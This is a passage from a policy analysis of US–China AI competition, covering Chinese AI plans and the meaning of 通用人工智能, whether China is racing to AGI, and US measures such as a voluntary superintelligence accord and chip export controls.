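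Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But a two-point difference near the top of a test can take months to close, and only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

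The latest evidence on China's gap with the United States is mixed. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. He made this claim just after that strong release and before the next American ones. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a general index, while Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 47. Ahmed, who gives these scores, warns that the gap could grow to nine months, a forecast that seems to rest partly on Epoch's figure for cyber tasks.

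None of these measures shows how many copies of a model a country can run, or how large a lead American developers would need to feel safe slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how large it would need to be, and none of them had a clear answer.

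## China's stated aim to lead in AI, from the 2017 plan to the 2026 Five-Year Plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, said it wanted to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. China's leaders have repeatedly restated that aim, most recently in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. It is much less clear that they want to build AGI, and the disagreement is largely about how to translate the term 通用人工智能.

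### The 2017 plan

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan has three stages, each with an output target for the "core" AI industry and a larger one for related industries. The figures below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by four specialists in Chinese technology policy.

| Stage | Aim | Core industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
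| 2020 | Keep pace with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications all lead the world | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

To meet its targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 22% a year between 2020 and 2025, and by about 20% a year after that. The targets for related industries are roughly seven to thirteen times as large as the core industry's. So by value, most of what the State Council promised was probably diffusion, meaning the use of AI in places like factories, farms and hospitals.

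In its 2017 plan, the State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. It described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted China to gain a "first-mover advantage". It isn't clear what China was meant to be first at, since the plan covers areas as varied as courts, elder care and driverless ships.

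Some of the research goals were very ambitious, including combinations of people and machines whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", and AI with strong powers of generalisation. The term 通用人工智能 appears at the end of the first of eight items in a box of research topics. DigiChina's translators rendered the phrase containing it as "data-driven common AI data models and theories".

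The State Council planned one large AI research project, supported by many existing programmes, but gave no budget for it. Public money was meant to guide investment, most of which would come from the market, and companies would choose their own technical routes. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI long before the state set any targets.

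### What the plan promised on safety

In its 2017 plan, the State Council said it wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". It called for research on law and ethics, tests of how risky and how interpretable AI systems are, and penalties for misusing data. It was mainly worried about jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It set a 2025 deadline for China to have its first AI laws and some ability to assess and control AI's dangers. The plan includes output targets but no figures for safety spending or staff.

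Chinese has one word for both "safety" and "security", so this part of the plan can be read two ways. DigiChina's translation refers to an "AI security supervision and evaluation system". In a comment under a post by fortyeridania (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the computer engineer Wei Dai retranslated this as an "AI safety" system. Either translation is defensible, since the passage covers both state secrets and the testing of AI products.

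Wei Dai was less sure about "robot alienation", which the State Council listed among the problems that countries should study together. The Chinese word usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation. Dai guessed that it might mean robots developing values alien to ours, while another commenter relayed a suggestion that it meant workers losing their jobs to robots. Because the phrase is so unclear, it is poor evidence that the Chinese government was worried about misaligned AI in 2017.

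### How a phrase can move money

Chinese planning works from the top down, but loosely. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compares it to a champagne pyramid. The top glass is the main problem the leadership sees in the current period, and solving it requires solving many smaller problems in the layers below. He calls the AI plan "not a moonshot" because it was closer to a wish list than to a single clear objective. Some of its phrases were there to placate parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster add that the plan mostly came from the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and tied AI to nearly every programme it had.

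A term in such a document might therefore reflect a ministry's bargaining or a few scientists' interests. It can still lead to spending, because ministries and local governments write their own plans to fulfil it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology soon issued a plan for 2018 to 2020 (included in DigiChina's *Translation*) that focused on combining AI with manufacturing, the ministry's own area of responsibility.

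Local officials have career reasons to support national AI goals. A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reports being told that a five-year plan's priorities usually influence the criteria for promoting provincial leaders. This is second-hand, but it fits what happened with data centres. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that local governments raced to build them to meet their targets, often without regard to electricity supply or demand.

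Much of the remaining support comes from subsidies and loans. In the same forum, Charles Sun of Yale describes a finance ministry proposal to give Chinese products a 20% advantage when public bodies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. Triolo reports that some large banks aimed to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30%.

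All of this can happen without a central AGI project. A mayor who has to show progress on "general AI" can fund an institute, a competition or a data centre whether or not he expects human-level AI. So ten local documents that repeat a central phrase aren't ten independent pieces of evidence about what the leadership wants.

### Xi's Politburo sessions and "AI+"

The Politburo, a group of about two dozen top Communist Party officials, holds regular study sessions. At an October 2018 session on AI, Xi Jinping called the technology a strategic lever for taking the initiative in global competition and urged scientists to enter its "uncharted zones". He led another session on AI in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released R1. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he spoke of the need to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and called for AI hardware and software that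 China could control itself.

Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) notes that he didn't mention it in April 2025 either. But the Politburo did use 通用人工智能 (general AI) in the official summary of an April 2023 meeting. The city of Beijing adopted its measures on general AI the following month.

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on "AI+", a programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The main targets are for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The programme also aims for a fully "smart" economy and society by 2035. These details come from Jeffrey Ding's translation of *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”* (2025), an article from the Chinese technology news site Synced.

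How hard the targets are to meet depends on what the penetration rate measures. Synced takes 90% to mean that nearly every industry and organisation, and most individuals, will be using agents or smart devices. But if the rate is the share of people who own a phone with an AI assistant, it could pass 70% as people replace their old phones, even if no factory changes how it works. Synced thinks 90% is likely because METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. But that trend measures what agents can do rather than how many people use them.

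The opinions also support AI chips, very large computing clusters and open-source software, and encourage universities to give students credit for open-source work. Synced mentions safety concerns about models that nobody can explain, false output and discrimination. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI.

### Half a sentence in the 2026 Five-Year Plan

A five-year plan covers the whole economy and ranks above a plan for a single technology. The 2026 plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another contributor to the DigiChina forum. The 2026 plan's stated purpose is to explain the state's strategic intentions and set the government's priorities, according to its introduction as translated in Sinocism's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

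The clause on general AI (通用人工智能) comes in a section on algorithms. In Euclera's English translation, it encourages work on agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". It sets no budget or deadline and names no ministry to carry it out.

In the plan, Chinese planners propose only to explore general AI, but they make stronger commitments on other technologies. They promise about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power capacity, for example, and 500,000 base stations for an advanced form of 5G. They give no figure for computer chips and basic software, but they call for "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs".

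A second mention appears in a box on frontier science, under brain research rather than AI, where the planners say they will "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, thinks the clause on pathways is the closest the plan gets to mentioning AGI, but the item on brain research comes at least as close. "Build" is a stronger word than "explore", although this item has no budget or date either and appears in the same paragraph as new treatments for brain diseases.

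Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the 2026 plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 plan includes the same Chinese term as one topic in a long research list, so Trivium's claim holds only if the term meant something else in 2017 or if such a listing doesn't count as a mention.

The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that officials see AGI as a longer-term goal, which seems right. The practical effect of the Five-Year Plan's clause on AGI will depend on the detailed plans that ministries and provinces write to carry it out.

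The planners also promise a system for managing AI risks over a product's whole life, with monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points to what the plan calls "trigger-based regulation" for new industries, in which officials let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. She says Chinese officials have taken a similar approach to generative AI. This can work well for problems that start small, such as fake videos, but would work poorly for a system whose first serious failure was a catastrophe.

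### Which targets did China meet?

The output targets are a weak test of success because the State Council did not define which companies belong to the core industry or to related industries. Officials could therefore meet a target by counting more companies. Yan (2026) reports in *15th Five-Year Plan* that AI-related industries should exceed 10 trillion yuan under the new plan. The State Council set the same figure in 2017 as its 2030 target for related industries. If the two categories match, the government has kept its original schedule.

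China met its 2025 aim of leading the world in some technologies and applications. According to Synced, Chinese developers had made all of the top 15 open models on one design ranking by August 2025. Brookings reports that Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. American companies still had the most capable models throughout 2025, but the target only required leadership in some areas. It is much harder to judge whether China achieved "major breakthroughs" in basic theory, because the plan sets no test for them.

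The legal target was modest, and China probably met it too. Rules on facial recognition took effect in June 2025, and rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September. But a general AI law, which officials began working on in 2023, was still unfinished that month, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* in The Wire China.

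China has made less progress on chips. The State Council named high-end chips as a weakness in 2017, and planners were still demanding breakthroughs in 2026.

Meeting a target doesn't prove the plan was responsible, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Triolo and Webster predicted in 2017 that private companies would make China a leader in several AI applications by 2030 anyway. DeepSeek, for example, began as an offshoot of a hedge fund. The plan may have helped by training engineers and by making AI respectable for local governments to fund.

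### What does 通用人工智能 mean?

The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two, 通用, mean "general" or "for general use". In June 2025, for instance, the industry ministry used 通用 to describe general large models, as opposed to models made for one industry.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the Chinese term in the 2017 plan clearly means AGI. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that Pei Wang proposed the term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as "AGI". Their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers used the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. CSET therefore maintains that China announced in the 2017 plan that it intended to create AGI.

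An article whose title begins *No, the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan* denies that the plan aimed at AGI. According to the discussion in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the article argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is usually the better translation. Costigan and Chan also prefer "general-purpose".

Chan's main evidence is an article that the party newspaper *People's Daily* published after the Politburo's 2023 meeting. The article contrasts general AI with specialised AI, which can only do particular tasks. This contrast supports Chan's reading, but the same passage also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises as people do and solves unfamiliar problems creatively. That is much more than a chatbot that can handle several kinds of work.

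The disagreement is partly the old one about how to define AGI. The system described in *People's Daily* would count as AGI under the 2020 survey's broad definition, but not necessarily under OpenAI's Charter, because the newspaper didn't say the system had to outperform people. Two translators can agree on what the Chinese author meant, yet one may write "AGI" and the other "general-purpose AI".

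The term's meaning also depends on who is using it. Alibaba's Eddie Wu says he means human-level cognitive ability, followed by superintelligence that improves itself. An official who wants general models in car factories probably means something that already exists. Hannas and Chang are right about where the term came from, but its origin doesn't establish what officials meant by it years later. If many of their documents are scientific papers, their finding may also apply more to researchers than to the State Council.

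The Chinese grammar in the 2017 plan doesn't show whether "general" describes the AI or the mathematical models. Even if the wording does mean AGI, the State Council was supporting research on models and theories as one topic among dozens. That is well short of announcing an intention to build AGI, as CSET claims China did.

The case for translating the term as "AGI" is stronger in 2026. General-purpose models were already on hundreds of millions of Chinese phones by then, so a plan to explore pathways towards them would be odd. The planners more likely meant a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, even if they hadn't decided how capable it should be. The next sentence does support the more modest translation, because it deals with general-purpose and industry-specific models.

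### Is China racing to AGI?

Johnson (2025), in a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, makes the fullest case that AGI is central to Chinese policy. According to Johnson, central leaders set a broad direction, local governments experiment, and the results shape national policy. Shanghai issued a notice in April 2025 that divided AGI into five fields, including robotics and brain-inspired AI, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. Johnson treats adoption and frontier research as one strategy, arguing that adoption brings in money and political support, while frontier research would give China advanced AI that no foreign government could cut off.

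The 2026 plan, published five months after the brief, gives this some support. In 2023 the city of Beijing wrote of "exploring new paths" to 通用人工智能. The clause in the national plan uses nearly the same Chinese words, so the central government may well have taken the phrase from the city, as Johnson's account would predict.

The brief is much less reliable on earlier national policy. Johnson quotes 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") from the 2017 plan, but a few paragraphs later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using the term. The term does appear in the 2017 text. The contradiction matters because Johnson argues that AGI moved from an implicit aim to an explicit one. If a passing mention in 2017 doesn't count as an explicit aim, other passing mentions shouldn't either.

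Johnson also finds AGI where Chinese officials did not mention it. Johnson claims that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions", treats the AI+ targets for agents and smart devices as a benchmark for "applied AGI", and cites the industry ministry's 2025 meeting on general large models in manufacturing as proof that AGI had entered industrial strategy. The brief leaves out the Politburo's 2023 statement, which is the best evidence that the term had reached the top of the party.

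Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing to AGI. They write that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and there was no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. The leaders wanted growth that relied less on cheap exports. The 2026 clause weakens this argument a little, but it still does not make AGI a target because it has no budget or deadline.

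Chan adds that people in China don't seem to believe that the first country to reach AGI will win everything. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference at Tsinghua University that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once somebody has shown that it works. If the leadership agrees, China isn't strictly in a race, because it would lose little by coming second. But Yao was giving his own view, and Xi's talk of seizing a decisive opportunity suggests that he does care about being early at something.

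Chan's argument against a secret programme is weaker. He reasons that a government hiding its interest in AGI would not use the term openly or let company founders discuss it. But a government could easily fund general research publicly while keeping one military programme secret. *PLA Daily translation*, which presents an article from the Chinese military's newspaper on how AGI would change warfare, reports that the prevailing view among experts is that China is not pursuing AGI. The newspaper article shows that people in the military are thinking about AGI, though armies study many weapons they aren't building.

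Brookings offers a third interpretation, in which China is running several races at once. It is trying to get more out of fewer chips, spread the use of Chinese models worldwide, and put AI into physical products. Chinese companies are expanding robotaxi services in cities abroad and trying to make humanoid robots by the thousands. ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself.

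This interpretation fits the official documents best because nearly all of their measurable AI targets concern output or adoption. It doesn't rule out an interest in AGI, since robotics funding could also help researchers like Song-Chun Zhu, who see embodied AI as the way to AGI.

Specialists also disagree about whether China's leaders see AI as unique. Chan thinks officials see it as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, thinks they see it as unlike any other technology. She expects planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer links, and warns that success is far from certain.

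On balance, the documents show that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI, is committed mainly to adoption and self-sufficiency, and supports AGI research as a long-term possibility. They don't show it hurrying to build AGI before the United States does.

### What would settle the question

Chan suggests watching whether China imports as many advanced chips as it can, centralises computing power, and stops its companies from giving away their best models. The limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips already suggest that China is not racing.

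The 2026 plan's measures on computing power are harder to interpret. They include a national network for sharing computing power between data centres and feasibility studies for extremely large clusters. Schaefer sees the network as a way to waste less of the hardware China already has, and the head of China's National Data Administration describes it as a long-term project. If the government took capacity away from companies like Alibaba and Tencent and gave most of it to one or two AGI developers, that would be a clearer sign that it was pursuing AGI.

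Open models are weaker evidence than Chan supposes, because a company that is behind can gain users by giving its models away even if it badly wants to reach AGI first. A sudden order to keep models closed would be significant, but it could also be a response to cyberattacks or other misuse.

Funding would be better evidence. The 2026 plan provides for the early launch of some major national science projects meant for 2035. If one of them had the stated goal of human-level AI, with a budget and a deadline, Jamestown's case would be much stronger. Judging provincial leaders on progress towards AGI would also make it much stronger, as long as officials defined AGI by what a system can do. If ministries instead spend the next few years using 通用人工智能 to mean customer-service agents and factory software, The Wire China's interpretation will look right.

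A secret programme might not appear in any of these documents. It would still need many advanced chips, and China has so few that its AI companies would probably notice if many were diverted to it.

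## The United States' stated aim of AI dominance

In January 2025, three days into his second term, President Trump made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". For several years before that, federal officials had described AI as a contest with China. The table lists the main steps. Only one, from an advisory body with no money to spend, called for building AGI.

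| Step | Calls for building AGI? | Money or power |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, final report (March 2021) | No | Advice to Congress |
| Chip export controls (October 2022) | No | Power to block sales |
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, annual report (November 2024) | Yes | Advice to Congress |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | No | More than 90 proposed federal actions, no budget of its own |
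| Genesis Mission order (November 2025) | No | Deadlines for the Energy Department, but no new money |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No | Voluntary promises by six companies |
| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | No | Coordination and a report |

### How China became the reason

President Obama's White House published two reports on AI in October 2016 and a third, on jobs, that December. It agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and thought worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It focused mostly on research, regulation and work, though it noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning.

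China's plan followed in July 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues noticed how closely it resembled the Obama reports. The Chinese planners wrote that the major developed countries were releasing AI strategies, so they evidently knew about the American work. Copying is harder to show, because almost any government writing about AI at that time would have covered research, skills, ethics and jobs. Two professors who had advised on the plan told The New York Times in 2017 that it was also influenced by the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo program over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

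Trump's first AI order, in February 2019, called for American leadership without naming China. The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was much blunter. In their final report, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They wanted Congress to raise civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and American chips to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. They also warned against comparing the contest to the race to the moon, because AI is many technologies and has no single finish line.

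In 2022, Congress approved about $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research in the United States. But it never came close to the $32 billion target for AI research, which a bipartisan group of senators was still requesting in May 2024.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024, its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI.

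The commission proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which requires suppliers to fill the rated orders before any others.

The commission did not say how much the programme would cost. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, about 0.4%, it would have cost nearly $120 billion a year. Meta alone plans to spend more than that in 2026, so money was probably not AGI developers' main constraint. The DX rating might have mattered more, because it could have given them priority for scarce equipment.

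The case for urgency was weak. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's long report contained almost nothing to support this. China's official documents do not support it either. Instead of creating the programme, Congress used its defence act for 2026 to ask the Pentagon for a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

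### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

*Winning the Race*, the White House's July 2025 plan, does not mention AGI, but it says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It proposes faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, and exports of complete American packages of chips, models and applications. It also proposes research on how AI systems work and tests of frontier models for national security risks.

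On the same day, Trump signed an order to promote the export packages. Deregulation was harder, because many AI rules are state laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that month against freezing those laws for ten years. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to limit the state laws anyway and told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*.

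In the Genesis Mission order, Trump compared his programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The programme uses AI companies' models as tools for better science and is not a national project to build AGI. Trump told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models that could help plan and run experiments in fields such as nuclear fusion and new materials. The department had 270 days to show the system working on at least one problem, subject to funding from Congress. By the end of 2025 it had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

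### No brakes, but some promises

Federal policy on the most capable models moved quickly in summer 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates an executive order on "advanced" AI innovation and security to 1 June and notes that two members of Congress, one from each party, were circulating a draft Great American AI Act that week. In August, the leading AI companies met officials at the White House to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the officials kept their rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers.

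By September, some chief executives of AI companies wanted to slow down, but Trump refused. Around the time of his summit with Xi Jinping, covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

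Each company promised four things:

- controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a board committee to oversee the rest

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies choose their own auditors, and there is no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A lenient auditor could therefore approve controls that a strict one would reject. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in Republic World, *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*).

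The order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" came the same day. It changes no statute, and for now the two terms have the same legal meaning, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition. A new definition could change which products existing AI laws cover if Congress adopted it.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to Trump's post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the force's task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Under Trump's own order, this means leading in AI, though taken literally it would be a commitment to build superintelligence.

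Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the Force will not do research. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it will also review how agencies hear about AI break-ins and other failures, and suggest better responses under the government's existing powers.

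The Justice Department then set up its own task force to coordinate investigations, act against misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

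On 3 December, officials met the accord's signatories, and the companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the month and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees "will aim" to have met by the January date. Outsiders can now check whether the companies keep to the schedule, but there is no penalty for missing it. The new Congress could change that, since Democrats won both chambers in November.

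### AGI, or American technology everywhere?

According to Townhall, Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that his group had to ensure "we stay the leaders in superintelligence", and that "the risk of not being first is high". The administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, however, and most of what the government has done would help American companies sell AI, whether or not anyone builds AGI.

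David Sacks, the administration's AI czar before Clayton, judged the contest largely by the market share of American chips and models. In August 2025 he wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office responsible for restricting exports, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate business.

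Chip sales are better evidence of the administration's priorities than speeches. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful though no longer leading chip, to Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut for the government. The administration would be very unlikely to sell such chips to its main rival if it thought that AGI was a few years away and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest. China limited imports of the same chips, so neither government behaved as if a race to AGI came before its commercial aims.

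American policy may still speed up AGI. OpenAI and its competitors want to build it, and the government is helping them get electricity, permits and lighter regulation. It can do this without sharing their goal or believing they will succeed. There could also be a classified AGI programme, though it would have to compete for chips and researchers with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

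### What the chip controls limit

Export controls are the part of American policy with the most legal force. The October 2022 rules cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Officials cited military modernisation, supercomputing and surveillance as reasons. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

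At first, a chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower connections but nearly the same calculating power. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 officials closed this gap by dropping the limit on connections. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Officials set the threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400.

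The controls have loosened and tightened several times since. Trump's officials stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. Permission to sell the H200, which has the same total processing performance as the H100, raised the performance available to Chinese buyers more than sixfold. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November 2026 that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could also be sold to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

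Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The export control office used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the customer. Its November 2026 rule largely reverses this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

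The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, these chips would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP of training. A Chinese company could still rent enough to run a model for customers or train a modest one, but training a frontier model this way would be very slow. The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might try to spread its work across several unconnected sites. That would work much better for answering customers' questions than for a single large training run.

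The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report how they use the chips. It also formally cancels Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip sales to most of the world and which Trump's officials had refused to enforce.

The Commerce Department issued the new rule on remote access to advanced AI chips, but the administration's announcement describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of a split between agencies. The law firm adds that the export control office had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. That support could help a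 company challenge the rule in court.

### Do the controls slow China down?

The export controls have made computing power scarcer in China. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money. The controls on manufacturing equipment also limit what Chinese chip makers can offer instead. In June 2025 the head of the American export control office estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. xAI's Colossus data centre started with 100,000 chips, each more powerful than Huawei's.

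Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% as local competitors took over. He argued that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep writing software for them, while those who can't will help Huawei improve. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but the argument doesn't depend on the company's motives, and DeepSeek's move towards Huawei chips is consistent with it.

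What happened to the H200 counts against the argument that selling chips to China will keep it dependent on American ones. Licensed chips were still not reaching China in September 2026, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, and said it was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Sales can't keep China dependent if its own government limits them. Unrestricted sales might have worked better in 2022, before Chinese companies had invested so much in alternatives.

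China wanted its own chips long before the US export controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, three years before its AI plan. But the controls probably turned a slow government project into an urgent need for private companies as well.

So the export controls can slow China's AI developers now but strengthen its chip industry later. Which effect matters more depends on when AGI is expected. China's shortage of computing power matters most if AGI is expected by 2030, but by the 2040s China may have a complete chip industry and no longer need American suppliers.

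Retaliation is another drawback. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and that a pause in China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Chip and electronics makers need all three.

### Did China's 2017 plan drive American policy?

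American officials have used China's plan to justify their own policies. When the Commerce Department announced the 2022 chip controls, Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler said that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030", which is the plan's target date. The National Security Commission's warning about the coming decade also relied on that ambition. Congress created the commission about a year after the plan came out, probably partly because of it.

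But some US policy predates China's July 2017 AI plan. In 2015, the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips for China's largest supercomputer because it suspected the machine was used in nuclear weapons research. In April 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage. The United States would very likely have restricted some chips and bought military AI even if it had no Chinese strategy to cite.

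More recent events explain the later steps better than the 2017 plan does. ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and made general AI a mainstream political subject. Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" in January 2025. Neither his Action Plan nor the Genesis Mission order mentions the 2017 plan. According to The Vanguard USA, the November 2026 chip rule came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to one of its customers. The 2017 plan gave American officials a date and an official Chinese statement to quote. It was one influence on the early steps, but there is little sign that it caused the later ones.

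### Companies that argue from China

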